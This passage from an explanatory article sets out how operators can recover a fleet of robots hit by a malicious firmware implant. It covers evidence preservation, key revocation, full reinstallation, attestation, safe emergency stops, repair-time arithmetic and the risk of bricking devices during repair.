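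The next step is to preserve evidence, which Dream (2026), from a security company that also detected the eScan attack, recommends doing alongside isolation. Switching a robot off erases any malicious code that exists only in its memory, so the staff could leave two or three running with their motors disconnected and copy their memory and storage. Regenscheid warns that overwriting the firmware can destroy evidence, and recommends keeping the attacked version where practical. On eScan computers, the implant left a log of its actions and compressed copies of files it had deleted, and an owner who reinstalled everything at once would have lost both.

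Then, before anyone restores the robots, the maker and the operator have to revoke every key and password the attacker could have obtained, because an attacker with a working key could reinfect the robots. Zorz reports that OPSSHIELD revoked the stolen key to its update store, removed the attacker's login key and deleted the copies of its servers that the attacker had made in the company's cloud account. The operator should change passwords from a clean computer, or the implant may capture the new ones.

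A stolen signing key is harder to deal with, because the robots have to stop trusting the matching public key. Robots that can't replace that public key will go on accepting the thief's updates, but a way to replace it gives attackers another target, a trade-off the NIST draft acknowledges. The original software in read-only memory may also trust the old public key, so a restored robot needs the new one before it goes back online.

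Restoring the robot means replacing all its software rather than deleting only the files known to be malicious. cPanel's *Why Can't I Clean a Hacked Machine?*, a guide for server administrators, explains that once an attacker has gained root access, nobody can prove the machine is clean without knowing everything that has happened on it. OPSSHIELD's first clean version removed the hidden program that gave root access, but the company needed a follow-up update to remove a scheduled task. MicroWorld's removal tool can also miss changes, because it only reverses those its programmers knew about. The tool may be enough for a home computer, but a company with sensitive data has good reason to reinstall everything.

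If the attacker got in through a flaw in version 8, restoring version 8 will let them back in. The NIST draft warns that this can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. The operator should also restore settings, maps and an AI model's stored memory from a backup made before the first possible infection, or recreate them.

After that, each robot should attest its software to a verifier that the attacker never controlled, using reference values the maker has rechecked since the attack. Robots that pass can reconnect a few at a time. Staff should watch each robot's network traffic from outside the robot for several days, and longer if they think the implant had a delayed trigger. A robot that contacts one of the attacker's addresses has to go back to the first step.

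### Stopping, visiting and saving a physical machine

The usual advice on isolation is for stationary computers. A robot may be crossing an aisle with a loaded shelf when it loses its connection, and an implant could use the loss as its trigger. People should therefore leave the floor before anyone isolates the robots, even if this gives the implant a few more minutes online.

An ordinary stop command passes through software that the attacker may control, so an emergency stop is more reliable if it cuts power to the motors through its own wiring. But cutting power isn't safe for every machine. A robot arm can drop its load unless a brake closes when the power fails, a drone will fall, and a chemical plant may need its cooling pumps for hours after the rest of the plant has stopped. Before an attack happens, operators need to work out a safe way to stop each kind of machine and test it with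 the normal software switched off.

The cost of repair depends heavily on whether someone has to visit each machine. If a technician needs 45 minutes per robot, 4,000 robots take 3,000 hours. With *n* robots, *t* hours of work on each, and *k* technicians who each work *h* hours a day,

days needed = *nt* / (*kh*)

Twenty technicians working six hours a day would take 25 days, not counting travel. If each robot had a ten-minute recovery program that any employee could start with a button and a USB stick, one person could repair a warehouse's forty robots in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Staff at a hundred warehouses could work at the same time, so the whole fleet might be back in service in a day. These times are illustrative, but they suggest that a recovery program could pay for itself in a single attack.

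A repair can also disable a machine. The NIST draft says that damaged firmware may leave a system permanently unusable, or usable only after the original manufacturer reprograms it. A power cut while the robot is rewriting its start-up code could cause the same damage as an attacker. The draft therefore requires that the update installer still work, or be recoverable at the next restart, if the power fails during an update.

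Suppose a repair permanently disables 0.5% of robots, or 20 out of 4,000. A trial on 40 robots has only about an 18% chance of showing the problem:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

A successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the repair is safe for the whole fleet. The maker should continue repairing machines in small groups and keep spare control boards ready.

It may be impossible to read or restore some parts, such as a motor controller with no recovery program and no way to check its firmware. If the implant could have reached such a part, replacing the part is the safest repair. On a cheap robot, the new part and the technician's time may cost more than the robot is worth.
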